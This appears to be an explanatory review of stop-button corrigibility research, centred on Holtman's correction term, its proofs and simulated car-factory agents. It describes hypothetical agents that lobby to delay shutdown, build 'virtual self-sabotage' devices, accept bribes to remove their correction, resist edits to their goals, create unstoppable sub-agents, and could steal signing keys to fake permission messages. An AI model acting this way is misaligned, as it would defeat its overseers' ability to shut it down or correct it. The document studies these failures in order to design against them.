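### When a press is certain

The 2015 correction term also has the division-by-zero problem that Armstrong had warned about. If the agent is sure that somebody will press the button in the next step, "baseline utility given no press" is an average over worlds with zero probability. Holtman reports that his simulated agent routinely makes such predictions because it can foresee the exact step at which somebody will press the button.

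He ran two versions of the correction term in the car factory. He had to interpret the term somewhat to adapt it to a world with many steps, and he took a₁ to be the action just before the button press.

The first version keeps both conditions and uses zero wherever a value is undefined. The agent then lobbies for a later press at every level of lobbying power shown. Even at a power of 0.2, where the uncorrected agent lobbies once, it spends most of the steps before the press lobbying. The bonus is now zero but the penalty remains, so an early press lowers the agent's utility more than it would with no correction. According to Holtman, no other constant would produce the right balance either.

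The second version drops the conditions and uses

$$E[U_N;a_1]-E[U_S;a_1]$$

This formula is always defined, and at lobbying powers of 0.2 and 0.5 the agent doesn't lobby. At 1.0 and above, it lobbies for an earlier press. The formula rescores the previous action under both reward functions. If that action was lobbying, it also produced nine petrol cars, worth 18 before a press and −18 after it. The difference gives the agent an unearned bonus of 36 when the press happens. Because of discounting, the bonus is worth more the sooner it comes, and with enough lobbying power, getting it earlier is worth the lost cars.

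Both versions still encourage the agent to gamble with the arm, because they calculate the correction from a point before the coin lands. Without the conditions, a losing agent no longer receives the full value of a win, but it still receives an average that includes wins.

### From conditional to counterfactual expectations

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the gambling. With a conditional expectation, the agent treats the unpressed button as evidence about the world, and with the arm in place, it infers that the coin probably landed heads. With a counterfactual expectation, it considers what would happen if something kept the button from being pressed while everything else stayed the same, so the coin could still have landed tails.

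Readers soon proposed ways to do this in the comments under So8res's *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (2014), the forum post that announced the paper. A commenter called Karl suggested calculating the correction after the agent has made its observation o:

$$f(a_1,o)=\max_b U_N(a_1,o,b)-\max_b U_S(a_1,o,b)$$

Here b ranges over the possible second actions. If the coin has landed tails, the highest value the baseline can take is 0, so the agent receives nothing for arranging a press. It chooses its first action as if it would keep pursuing the baseline even after a press. Holtman's later correction term has a similar form.

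Karl's version still subtracts U_S, so the agent has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Another commenter, lackofcheese, proposed adding the two utilities instead. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N for what it does plus the best U_S it could have achieved by shutting down at that point. If somebody presses it, the agent gets U_S for what it does plus the best U_N it could have achieved by continuing. Leaving out the stop code now lowers the agent's total utility whether or not anyone presses the button. How much baseline utility the agent will give up to keep the code depends on how the designers scale U_S against U_N. lackofcheese worried that an agent convinced it had to take over the world to save it might still build an army of sub-agents that ignore shutdown commands.

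Nate Soares (So8res) rewrote the proposal with the "do" operator from causal inference, which sets a variable to a value without changing its causes. After a press, the agent would get U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)], and without a press it would get U_N + E[U_S | do(press)]. He thought this seemed to meet all five desiderata, though he expected it too would have some undesirable property.

So8res later specified that the agent calculates this expectation from what it knew before the observation. The coin example shows one failure. With the arm in place, heads is worth 10 and tails leads to a press and a bonus of 5, for an average of 7.5, while watching the coin is worth 5. The table compares the three methods, leaving out U_S because it contributes the same amount in both columns.

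| Baseline utility credited to the agent after a press | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average over worlds where nobody pressed the button | 5 | 10 |
| Average before the toss, with the button forced to stay unpressed | 5 | 7.5 |
| Best value available after the coin has landed | 5 | 5 |

Armstrong found a different flaw in So8res's version in the same discussion. Suppose people are certain to press the button, and somebody offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of baseline utility now and gets 2 back if there is no press. The agent will lose 1, but its bonus comes from an imagined world without a press, where the deal earns it 1. So8res replied that the agent could refuse a deal that depended on whether people physically pressed the button, because its imagined world changes only the internal variable that records a press. The agent would accept a deal that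 depended on that variable, and he conceded that people could exploit the agent this way. The obvious fix was to make the agent act as if nobody could base a decision on the variable, but he thought this would be very hard to set up.

Arbital describes another approach, by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. Their agent looks for an action that is optimal given how likely that action makes a button press. With ordinary conditional probabilities, there may be no such action. In the asteroid example, an agent that assumes a 10% chance of a press will plan to press the button if the asteroid hits. That plan makes a press 99% likely, so the agent does better by switching to a plan to press only if the asteroid misses. A press is then 1% likely, and the agent returns to its first plan. Olah and Taylor therefore used the "do" operator, so that the agent would see no point in linking the button to the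 asteroid. But Arbital suggests that such an agent might misbehave because it assigns little or no probability to the actual world, where the button and other events are connected.

The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* makes a similar objection to designs that use a causal counterfactual or imitate one with a rare event, as in the wristband robot's human ID checks. The agent ignores most of what is likely to happen, so it has strange beliefs about how a button press relates to people's intentions and behavior. It may plan for a world where people try to press the button, nothing happens, and they use bombs instead. Telling people not to use bombs if the button fails would be a brittle and unrealistic fix. The post favors a form of indifference that avoids causal counterfactuals, but leaves open whether one exists.

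## Holtman's correction term and the proof that it works

The 2015 term calculates the correction from just before the button press, whereas in Holtman's design the agent calculates it from the state of the world after the press. Holtman also makes the reward function part of the world, where it can change. He proves that, under stated conditions, an agent with this correction meets desiderata 1 and 5.

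### A reward function that the world can change

Holtman calls a reward function Platonic if it is outside the world, as in the 2015 model. Such models are common and simple, but they can't show whether an agent would protect its goal or let someone change it.

In Holtman's model, a full state rx combines the reward function r in the agent's memory with everything else, x. Since x includes a complete record of the past, it shows whether and when anyone pressed the button. An action a turns rx into a new state sy with probability p(rx, a, sy), where s is the reward function in memory one step later. If s differs from r, the agent, a programmer or some accident has changed the reward function. The probability p covers all of these causes without distinguishing between them.

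The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the function it holds now:

$$\pi^*(rx)=\arg\max_a\sum_{sy}p(rx,a,sy)\,\bigl(r(rx,sy)+\gamma V(r,sy)\bigr)$$

The value function now takes two inputs:

$$V(r_c,rx)=\sum_{sy}p(rx,\pi^*(rx),sy)\,\bigl(r_c(rx,sy)+\gamma V(r_c,sy)\bigr)$$

Here r_c scores the future, while the r inside the state determines what the agent does in that future. The two can differ. For example, V(R_N, R_S x) is the score under R_N of a future in which the agent pursues R_S.

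A car factory that runs forever makes this concrete. With γ = 0.9, an income of 20 in every step has a discounted total of 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and an income of 10 has a total of 100. If the agent keeps whichever function it starts with, the four possible values are:

| Function that scores the future | Agent holds R_N and makes petrol cars | Agent holds R_S and makes electric cars |
|---|---|---|
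| R_N | 200 | 100 |
| R_S | −200 | 100 |

An agent that holds R_N compares the two numbers in the top row, so it treats rewriting its memory to R_S as a loss of 100. It also gains nothing by rewriting its memory so that each petrol car counts for a million, because it still scores the cars at 2 each when it decides whether to make that change. Holtman cites a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that agents of this kind have an incentive to keep their future reward functions equivalent to the present one. But the agent will accept a change if preventing it would lose too much reward.

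Only the reward function becomes part of the world. The discount factor and the procedure that searches for the best action stay outside it, where nothing can damage them. The agent also knows the full state and the exact probabilities, which no real agent could know.

### The correction at the moment of the press

The agent's complete reward function R has three cases, depending on what x shows about the button:

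$$R(rx,sy)=\begin{cases}R'_N(rx,sy)&\text{if nobody has pressed it}\\R_S(rx,sy)+f_c(rx)&\text{if somebody has just pressed it}\\R_S(rx,sy)&\text{if somebody pressed it earlier}\end{cases}$$

R′_N is the baseline reward plus the penalty g for letting the means of shutdown fail. In the examples below g is zero, so R′_N and R_N are the same. The correction term is

$$f_c(rx)=V(R'_N,R'_N\,x)-V(R_S,R_S\,x)$$

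The agent calculates each value by imagining that its memory holds a different function while the rest of the world stays as it is when the button is pressed. The first value is a bonus equal to what an R′_N maximizer could still earn from that point. The second is a deduction equal to what an R_S maximizer could still earn.

In the endless factory, the bonus is 200 and the deduction is 100, so the correction f_c is 100. After the press the agent makes electric cars worth 100, which with the correction gives it 200, the same as it would have earned from petrol cars without a press. The bonus alone would raise its total after a press to 300, so it would try to get the button pressed. If only the deduction applied, it would get 0 after a press and would try even harder than an uncorrected agent to prevent one.

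With the correction, the timing of the press doesn't affect the agent's total either. If the press comes after step 6, the agent earns 93.7 before it, and the 200 it has from then on is worth 106.3 after discounting. If the press comes after step 7, the two amounts are 104.3 and 95.7. The total is 200 in both cases, so an agent that gives up a car to delay the press gains nothing in return. Without the correction, the same delay would raise its total from about 147 to about 152, not counting the car it gives up.

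The correction term f_c depends on how much reward the agent can still earn. In the 25-step factory, f_c is about 86 if the button is pressed after step 6, with 19 steps left, and 10 if it is pressed with one step left. Programmers who balanced the rewards by hand had to raise the reward for every electric car to 2.0 before starting the agent, which also adds about 86 over 19 steps. With f_c, the agent calculates this amount when the button is pressed and receives it all at once, and the rewards for individual cars stay the same.

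This also avoids two faults of the 2015 term. The agent doesn't average over worlds in which nobody pressed the button, so there is no longer a division by zero when a press is certain. It doesn't rescore its last action under both functions, so it gets no unearned bonus for having lobbied. The formula Karl posted on the forum subtracts the same two quantities for an agent with one action left, and V extends them to any number of steps.

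Holtman also tested f_c on the gamble for twenty cars or none, with the arm that presses the button after a loss. The agent refused at a 30% or 40% chance of winning, was indifferent at 50%, and gambled at 60% and 70%. It would make the same choices if the arm didn't exist. When the agent loses the gamble, it loses one step's production but nothing more from the press that follows, so it compares 40 times the chance of winning with a certain 20.

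The agent still fails desideratum 3 when the odds are good, because it takes a gamble that may end with its own arm pressing the button. Holtman attributes this to the simulation, in which building the arm took no resources and the agent couldn't gamble without it. If building the arm took resources and the agent could take the same gamble without it, the agent wouldn't build it.

In a later forum comment, Holtman says he no longer fully supports his earlier view that the 2015 attempt failed partly because of its Platonic model. He now thinks that the model mattered little and that Soares and colleagues used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual as defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. This explains the gambling well but doesn't fully explain why the 2015 agent left out the code that would have let its machines stop. That agent received compensation for any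 damage to its shutdown, and f_c contains the same kind of deduction.

### The simulated factory

Holtman ran the 25-step factory with and without f_c at five levels of lobbying power:

| Lobbying power | Press without a correction | Press with f_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | end of step 7 | end of step 6 |
| 0.5 | end of step 12 | end of step 6 |
| 1.0 | end of step 25, when production is over | end of step 6 |
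| 2.0 | never | end of step 6 |
| 5.0 | never | end of step 6 |

With f_c, the trace is the same at every level. The agent makes petrol cars for six steps, people press the button when they would have pressed it anyway, and the agent then makes electric cars until the end. Its total utility is about 186, the same as if the button had never existed.

The simulator prints every course of action that ties for the best score. It printed only one for each run with f_c, so the agent strictly prefers not to lobby. It has this preference because it would have to give up a car to lobby. If it didn't have to, f_c would leave it indifferent, and it might lobby.

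### The proof

These runs cover one small world. To show that the agent behaves this way more generally, Holtman proves that it acts exactly like an R′_N maximizer until the press and exactly like an R_S maximizer from then on. He assumes three conditions:

- **C1:** An agent that holds R, R′_N or R_S always chooses an action that leaves its reward function unchanged. If its chosen action can lead from rx to sy, then s = r.
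- **C2:** The rewards don't depend on which of these functions the agent holds. A function that counts cars satisfies this condition, while one that paid extra for having R_S in memory would not.
- **C3:** The physics doesn't depend on it either. The same command has the same effects whichever function is in memory. In symbols, p(rx, a, ry) has the same value whether r is R, R′_N or R_S.

C1 simplifies every formula in the proof because it ensures that an agent that starts with R keeps R, so only the rest of the world varies. Otherwise, each calculation would also have to include futures in which the agent has switched to another goal. C2 and C3 then let Holtman replace one function with another throughout a formula without changing the result.

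**After the press.** Suppose somebody pressed the button in an earlier step. From then on, R gives the same rewards as R_S. By C2 and C3, neither those rewards nor the effects of the agent's actions change if R_S is in memory instead of R. The agent therefore makes the same calculation as an R_S maximizer, and the results are the same:

$$\pi^*_p(Rx)=\pi^*_p(R_S x)\qquad V(R,Rx)=V(R_S,R_S x)$$

**At the press.** Now suppose somebody has just pressed the button. The only difference is that the agent also receives f_c in this step. The size of f_c depends on the state the agent is already in, so it is the same for every available action and can't change which one is best. The agent still acts like an R_S maximizer, which completes the proof for desideratum 1. Its expected utility is

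$$\begin{aligned}V(R,Rx)&=V(R_S,R_S x)+f_c(Rx)\\&=V(R_S,R_S x)+V(R'_N,R'_N x)-V(R_S,R_S x)\\&=V(R'_N,R'_N x)\end{aligned}$$

The deduction cancels what the agent will actually earn after the button press, leaving only the bonus. In the endless factory, that bonus is the 200 from before.

**Before the press.** Holtman writes out every possible future step by step and stops wherever somebody presses the button. All the rewards up to that point come from R′_N. What remains at each press is a term V(R, Rx), and the last result allows him to replace it with V(R′_N, R′_N x). Futures without a press contain only R′_N rewards anyway. After the replacements allowed by C2 and C3, the whole formula is the one that an R′_N maximizer would use to choose its action:

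$$\pi^*_p(Rx)=\pi^*_p(R'_N x)$$

This is desideratum 5. The fixed rule for breaking ties ensures that equal formulas lead to equal actions.

The last step of the proof is easiest to see in the factory. Suppose an action earns c now and leads to a press with probability q. Its expected utility is

$$c+0.9\,\bigl(q\times200+(1-q)\times200\bigr)=c+180$$

The probability q disappears from the calculation. Building ten petrol cars gives a utility of 200 and lobbying gives 198, so the agent builds ten cars no matter how much lobbying would affect q.

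The agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of the button press, and in some unusual cases this prediction affects what the agent does. Holtman therefore warns that it isn't quite accurate to summarize the result by saying that the agent believes nobody will ever press the button.

One such case follows from the formula for f_c. Suppose that after a press, people would cut the power to any factory that still made petrol cars. The agent calculates its bonus by imagining an R_N maximizer in that situation. The best that maximizer could do is make electric cars, so the bonus falls from 200 to 100. The deduction is still 100, so f_c is zero. A press now leaves the agent with 100 instead of 200, so it has the same reason to lobby as it would without the correction.

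All three conditions hold in this example, because people respond to the cars and not to the agent's memory. The proof also holds, since an R_N maximizer would also want to avoid a press that exposed it to a power cut. But the agent fails desideratum 2. The correction removes the agent's interest in its own change of goal, but not any interest it has in how other people behave after a press. The earlier objection about people turning to bombs rests on the same weakness.

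### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman couldn't find a way to complete the proof without C3, so he asked what an agent might do in a world where that condition failed. He found that it could build a device that reads the reward function in the agent's memory and disables electric car production if that function is R_S.

The device never goes off in reality, because after the press the agent still has R in its memory, even though R now gives the same rewards as R_S. But the agent calculates the deduction V(R_S, R_S x) for a hypothetical version of itself that does hold R_S. In that hypothetical factory, the device stops the electric cars and the deduction falls from 100 to 0. The correction rises to 200, and the agent gets 300 after the press instead of 200. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage.

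| Situation in the endless factory | Real earnings after the press | Bonus | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Real damage that stops electric car production | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Device that reacts to R_S in memory | 100 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| The same device, with the repaired term f_cT | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

The agent gains nothing from real damage because its earnings fall by as much as the deduction does. The device lowers only the deduction, so the agent has an incentive to build it.

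The agent, which was corrigible under C3, then also has a reason to lobby for people to press the button sooner. The extra 100 loses 10 in value for every step the agent waits, while the agent gives up only 2 for each step it lobbies. In a simulation with lobbying power 0.6, the agent made petrol cars for two steps, built the device at step 3 and then lobbied for two steps, so people pressed the button at the end of step 5. With lobbying power 1.5, it lobbied in the first two steps and built the device in the third, and people pressed the button at once.

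One possible defense is to make the device impossible to build. After a press, an agent with R and an agent with R_S act identically, so the device can't distinguish them by their behavior and has to detect a physical difference inside the computer. Designers could shield the computer, surround it with sources of electromagnetic, acoustic and gravitational noise, and penalize the agent for entering the protected zone. The agent would then lose more utility by building a detector than it could gain from having one.

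Holtman isn't satisfied with this defense, because an imperfect agent might misunderstand physics and design a detector that could never work. The agent would still have a reason to build it, because the sabotage only has to succeed in the agent's own calculations.

His better solution changes how the agent imagines the two alternatives. In the original term, it imagines a world with R′_N in its memory and a world with R_S in its memory, and the device can tell these apart. In the repaired term, R stays in memory in both worlds, and the agent substitutes the other function only when it calculates rewards:

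$$f_{cT}(rx)=V^{TN}(R'_N,rx)-V^{TS}(R_S,rx)$$

TN means that an agent with R in its memory acts as if R were R′_N, and TS means that it acts as if R were R_S. Both terms now use the state rx, whereas f_c used R′_N x in one and R_S x in the other. A device that triggers when it detects R_S will therefore always find R and never trigger, even in the outcomes the agent predicts.

The agent could instead build a device that reacts to R, but the device would stop both real and imagined electric car production. Real earnings and the deduction would both be zero, and the total would still be 200. The agent would gain nothing from paying for the device and damaging its factory.

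The proof for f_cT follows the same steps but doesn't need C2 or C3. Holtman used those conditions to compare worlds with different functions in memory, and every world in this proof has R in memory. The only remaining condition is CC1, a version of C1. It requires that the real agent, the agent that treats R as R′_N, and the agent that treats R as R_S all choose actions that preserve R.

The repair makes the design partly Platonic again, because the substitution happens outside the world, where no device can detect it. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because the new equations compare the agent with one that has R in memory but acts as if R were R_S, instead of with an ordinary R_S maximizer. But the proof now covers a larger set of possible worlds. Holtman thinks that C2 and C3 came mostly from his choice of model and notation, but that some version of C1 is unavoidable. C1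 fails if something can destroy the agent's reward function or bribe the agent to change it.

### Planning as if no press will come

Even when every condition holds, the agent prepares badly for a button press that it can foresee. Holtman gave it the option of stopping petrol car production for one step to upgrade its assembly line. In one set of simulations, the upgrade doubled petrol production to twenty cars per step. The agent made the upgrade whether the chance came at step 3, 4, 5 or 6. When it came at step 6, people pressed the button immediately afterwards, and the agent never used the new equipment.

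The purchase lost the factory ten cars and brought it nothing, but it still raised the agent's utility. An R_N maximizer with the new equipment could have earned about 346 over the remaining 19 steps, compared with 173 without it. The bonus credits the agent for these potential petrol cars even though nobody will build them, so f_c rises from about 86 to about 259.

It also passes up investments that would pay off. In another set of simulations, the upgrade at step 3 increased electric car production instead. The agent refused it when the new line could make 15 or 20 electric cars per step, and accepted it at 25, 30 and 35. Before a press, 20 electric cars earn no more than 10 petrol cars, so the upgrade looked worthless to the agent. But the extra income after the press would have been worth about 57 at step 3, and the upgrade cost 20. At 25 electric cars per step, the upgrade was worth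 having even if nobody pressed the button, so the agent accepted it.

Holtman accepts this drawback of the design. An uncorrected agent would take the expected button press into account and make better investments, but it would also try to change when the press happens. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which generalizes the work on stop buttons, Holtman says that his safety layer creates "a type of bureaucratic blindness".

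This blindness also has advantages. People may take a long time to notice that an agent is doing something harmful, argue about it and decide to press the button. A corrected agent is indifferent to how long this takes, whereas an uncorrected one would gain from prolonging every stage.

Designers could reduce the blindness by giving the agent only part of the correction. Holtman tried 90% of f_c in a simulation with a second assembly line. In the endless factory, this would make a press worth

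$$100+0.9\times100=190$$

which is the same as 90% of the baseline value plus 10% of the shutdown value. The agent would then give some weight to what happens after the press, but a press would leave it 10 worse off, which gives it a weak reason to lobby. Holtman's agent did lobby in his simulation. Raising the share of the correction weakens that reason, but it also leaves the agent with less reason to prepare for the press.

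*Corrigibility Transformation* claims that earlier work had not specified goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Holtman's agent gets as much baseline reward as a baseline maximizer until the button is pressed, but it then has the wrong equipment for its new goal. This matters most when people could have told it well in advance that its goal would change.

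## Protecting the layer, the button and the means of shutdown

Holtman's proof relies on condition C1, which says that the agent always chooses actions that leave its reward function unchanged. His design also needs a working button. His equations for obedience don't require the factory to remain able to make electric cars. An agent will maintain its reward function, button and equipment only if neglecting them would lower its utility. The correction term f_c gives it a reason to protect its reward function, but not the button or the equipment it will need after the button is pressed.

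### Why the agent guards its reward function

The agent scores every future by its current reward function, so it has a reason to avoid creating a successor agent with different goals. To find out which changes it would refuse, Holtman gave the agent with f_c an extra option at step 3, to rewrite one number in its reward function while building its usual ten petrol cars.

In one set of simulations, the rewrite changed the value of an electric car before the button press from its usual 1. The agent was indifferent to changing it to 0.5 or 1.5, but refused to change it to 2, 2.5 or 3. A petrol car is worth 2, so a successor that values electric cars at 1.5 still makes petrol cars. At 2, the successor might make either kind, and each electric car made instead of a petrol car is a loss under the current function.

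In another set, the rewrite changed the value of a petrol car after the button press from its normal −2. The agent was indifferent to a rewrite that set the value to 0.5, since electric cars would still be worth more, but refused rewrites that set it to 1, 1.5 or 2. Holtman calls a new function materially different if it leads to actions that no longer maximize the old one. The agent refused every materially different function and was indifferent to the others.

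The refusals in the second set are harder to explain, because before a press the agent plans as if it would go on making petrol cars. Holtman proves that it will protect R_S anyway. Let R_S^Δ be an altered version of R_S. If somebody presses the button while the successor holds the altered version, the agent's current function gives that future a value of

$$V(R_S,R_S^{\Delta}x)+V(R'_N,R'_N x)-V(R_S,R_S x)$$

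The first term is what the successor will actually earn after the button press, measured by the original R_S. The other two are the bonus and the deduction in f_c. If nobody has altered R_S, the first and last terms cancel and the agent keeps the whole bonus. A successor with altered goals earns less by the original R_S, but the deduction stays the same, so the agent loses the difference.

In the endless factory, suppose the rewrite makes petrol cars worth 2 after the button press. The successor then keeps making petrol cars, which scores −200 under the original R_S. With a bonus of 200 and a deduction of 100, a press leaves the agent with −100 instead of 200.

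The proof requires some chance of a press, because the agent loses nothing if nobody ever presses the button. The incentive also shrinks as that chance falls. If the button can only be pressed at the end of the current step, with a 1% chance, the rewrite lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.9 × 0.01 × 300 = 2.7, so the agent would give up one petrol car, but not two, to prevent it.

This gives the agent a reason to pass its shutdown behavior on to successor agents, as desideratum 4 requires. The 2015 correction term did not provide such a reason. But the agent has the same reason to resist its programmers if they try to edit its memory directly, so people have to make corrections through the button. The agent also protects any mistake in R_S, and Holtman points out that designers have to complete R_S before they start the agent.

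### Scrambling, bribes and threats

The agent has an incentive to preserve its reward function, but it may not succeed and may not always try. Holtman illustrates this with two creatures. The first, the Unstoppable Weasel, enters the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function. The agent can do nothing to stop it, so no agent in that world can be corrigible.

The Bribal Cat appears just before step 3 and offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes f_c from its reward function. In the simulation, the agent refused an offer of four cars but accepted an offer of six. Its successor then lobbied to delay the button press, as an uncorrected agent would.

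Keeping f_c is worth little to the agent because it doesn't value f_c for its own sake. By its current reward function, a successor that lacks f_c is worse only because it will give up some cars in order to lobby. Four cars are worth 8 and six are worth 12, so the agent must expect this loss to be between 8 and 12.

The agent also foresees the Cat's offer and may prepare for it. With lobbying power 1.5, it lobbied for an earlier button press in the first two steps and accepted the bribe in the third. People pressed the button at once, so its successor had no time to waste cars on lobbying. Holtman finds it very encouraging that an agent about to lose its reward function tries to make its successor do well by the original one. Here, though, the agent did so by hastening the press of its own button while f_c was still in force. He leaves open whether an attacker could exploit this behavior.

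One defense is to penalize any change to the stored function:

$$R(rx,sy)-\begin{cases}10{,}000&\text{if }s\neq r\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With this penalty, which is worth 5,000 petrol cars, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. The penalty raised the number of cars it required by exactly 5,000.

Holtman warns against setting the penalty too high, because the agent would then divert resources into defenses against unlikely hazards, such as a giant meteorite hitting its computer. It would also be easier to extort. Suppose an attacker threatens to change the function unless the agent hands over two cars, which are worth 4. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent gains by handing them over if it thinks there is even a 1 in 2,500 chance that the attacker will carry out the threat. Without the penalty, an agent threatened with the removal of f_c would hand them over only if that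 chance were at least about one in three.

Designers could also reward the agent for raising an alarm when it expects to lose its reward function. Holtman thinks this would probably be straightforward, and that agents would often call for help anyway if that made an attack less likely to succeed. An agent that wants a bribe has no such reason to call for help, so designers would need to reward it for raising the alarm.

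### Making the button expensive to touch

The correction term protects the button less than it protects the reward function. Because the term leaves the agent with nothing to gain or lose from a press, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. In the earlier test, a 1% gain in one step's production was enough to make the agent press or disable the button, and the agent also took good gambles that might end with its own arm pressing it.

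Touching the button therefore has to take resources. Holtman thinks that disabling it should take the most, because an agent that silently disables its button is more dangerous than one that presses it. He suggests replacing the physical button with a stream of messages:

1. A remote operations center, run by people, regularly sends the agent a message that permits it to keep using R_N.
2. The center signs each message with a private key, a secret code that the agent doesn't have.
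3. A process inside the agent's computer checks the signatures. If valid messages stop arriving, it treats this as a button press.

People press the button by telling the center to stop sending messages. Smashing the receiver or cutting the connection has the same effect, so the agent can't disable the button by breaking something and would have to supply valid messages itself. The agent's incentive to preserve its reward function also protects the process that checks the signatures.

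The operations center is the weak point, because an agent with the center's private key could build a fake center and give itself permission indefinitely. Holtman says that cracking the encryption is possible in theory but would take a lot of resources, so the agent might attack the real center and steal the key instead. He relies on physical, cyber and institutional security to make stealing the key resource-intensive too. But these measures deter the agent only while an attack would lose it more utility than it stands to gain, and he concedes that a clever attacker might create conditions in which an unusual baseline makes tampering worthwhile.

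The design also makes the button easier to press. Jamming a signal may take very few resources, and an agent whose baseline happened to reward jamming it would shut itself down. That would violate desideratum 3, although it is the less dangerous mistake.

Designers could add a rule to R_N that subtracts reward whenever an object enters a safety zone around the computer and the receiver. Holtman treats this rule as an extra safeguard, because the agent may find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

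Who should run the center remains an open question. An agent that exploits a loophole may be very profitable for its owners, who would have a reason to keep the messages coming. Holtman suggests that emergency services may need the power to press the button of a fast and powerful agent without consulting its owners, and he leaves it to policy makers to resolve that conflict of interest.

### Keeping shutdown possible

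The agent has no comparable reason to protect the equipment it needs for R_S, since f_c compensates it for any loss of reward after a press. That is why the agent in the earlier simulation wouldn't give up one car to stop the process that later disabled its electric car line.

An uncorrected agent does make that sacrifice, because it foresees that it will need electric cars after the press. To restore part of this foresight, Holtman puts the following penalty in the position he had reserved for g in the extended baseline R′_N:

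$$g_c(rx,sy)=\begin{cases}-10{,}000&\text{if }V(R_S,R_S x)<\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

V(R_S, R_S x) is how much reward an R_S maximizer could still get if it took over in state x. In the endless factory, it is 100 while the electric car line works and 0 if the factory can make only petrol cars. The agent receives the penalty in every step in which this value is below the threshold τ, which was 5 in all the simulations.

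With both f_c and g_c, the agent builds one fewer car at step 3 and stops the destructive process. People press the button after step 6 as usual, and the agent makes electric cars until the end instead of standing idle from step 10.

The penalty doesn't give the agent a new reason to lobby, because a state in which shutdown would fail lowers the agent's utility by the same amount no matter when the button is pressed. The penalty is part of the reward R′_N before a press and part of the bonus afterwards, since the agent calculates the bonus by imagining that it continues with R′_N.

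A threshold of τ = 5 protects only a minimum value under R_S. An endless factory that could make just one electric car per step would have a value of 10, so the agent could let nine tenths of its electric capacity decay without penalty. Designers could raise τ, but the agent would then give up more petrol cars to maintain electric capacity, which departs further from the original baseline. They also have to fit τ to the scale of R_S. If R_S only subtracts points for continued activity, a perfect shutdown scores 0, so a threshold of 5 would penalize the agent in every state.

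Because the penalty is so large, the agent is again vulnerable to extortion. Anyone able to destroy the electric car line could demand a few cars, and the agent would hand them over even if it thought the threat was probably a bluff. Holtman claims only that g_c satisfies desideratum 6 in a world that isn't actively hostile to this goal.

### Sub-agents that keep working

In the simulation with a second petrol car line, the main agent chooses between two equally expensive sub-agents, only one of which can stop. Holtman compared four versions of the main agent:

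| Main agent | Sub-agent it builds | Lobbying | When it sends a stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | One that can stop | For a later press | Just before the press |
| f_c | Indifferent between the two | None | After the press, if the sub-agent can stop |
| f_c and g_c | One that can stop | None | After the press |
| 90% of f_c, without g_c | One that can stop | For a later press | After the press |

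The signal takes one step to arrive, so the uncorrected agent sends it early to stop the second line in time. An agent with the full correction waits for the press, because until then it plans as if petrol cars would keep their value. The second line therefore builds ten more petrol cars after the press, which are worth −20 in total under R_S.

The endless factory illustrates why g_c changes the agent's choice. After a button press, the agent's own electric cars earn 10 per step and an unstoppable second line loses 20, for a discounted total of −100. This is far below the threshold of 5, so the agent avoids building that line. If the sub-agent can stop, the factory loses 10 in the first step and earns 10 in every later one, so the total is 80 and there is no penalty.

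But the agent could still build a smaller line that never stops. Four unwanted petrol cars per step would lose 8, leaving the factory with 2 per step and a total of 20. This is above the threshold, so the agent would again be indifferent and would leave out the stop function if that saved even a fraction of a car. Soares and colleagues had proved that an agent with the 2015 correction term would leave it out no matter how much harm resulted. With g_c, the agent does so only when the remaining value, as measured by R_S, stays above τ.

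Some sub-agents incur no penalty, whatever their size. Holtman gives the example of a line that builds only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so it gives no negative reward for engines, and neither f_c nor g_c gives the agent any reason to make the line stoppable. Even if the line had a stop function, the agent would have a reason under R_S to use it only if the freed resources could go into electric cars.

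Holtman considers several ways to close this gap:

- The agent may want control over its sub-agents anyway. If it is uncertain which tasks it will need done later, sub-agents that it can stop and reassign are more useful.
- Society could make sub-agents with built-in stop functions cheaper to assemble from parts on the open market than sub-agents without them.
- R_S or g_c could penalize any state that contains an unstoppable sub-agent built by the agent. Designers would then have to define "stopped" and "built by the agent" with as few loopholes as possible.
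- Designers could keep the agent's projects separate from other people's. If its property had clear boundaries, stopping could mean reducing motion and energy use within them.

The last suggestion addresses the case of the hobby club whose members build petrol engines for the agent's cars. The agent can withdraw its subsidy after the button is pressed, but Holtman asks whether it would have the right to disband the club, or an obligation to stop its members from starting another with their own money.

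For desideratum 4, he assumes that the agent's own need for control will be enough and treats the other measures as welcome additions. This is the weakest part of his claim to meet all six desiderata. He proves that the agent has an incentive to preserve R_S in its successors, but he expects, without proving it, that the agent will avoid unstoppable sub-agents that work on parts of a task.

### Carey and Everitt's stricter criteria

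In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt judge an agent by what it does and how this affects people, whatever its utility function rewards. In their model, the agent acts, a human decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent acts again. H = 0 means that the human requests a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and all its sub-agents have shut down. U is the human's own utility, with zero as a neutral level, and U_{S=0} is what it would be after a shutdown. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three criteria:

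- Obedience means that a request always leads to a shutdown, even in situations where the human would not normally make one: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance means that the human requests a shutdown whenever the information they have makes continuing worse for them in expectation than a shutdown. The agent has to ensure that the human is vigilant.
- Caution means that shutting the agent down would do no harm on average: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

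Without the caution requirement, an agent could avoid being switched off by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human wouldn't switch it off if shutdown would be worse than letting it continue.

An agent that meets all three criteria can't leave the human with negative expected utility. When a shutdown would be better, a vigilant human requests one and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as a shutdown. The human's expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that this value is at least zero.

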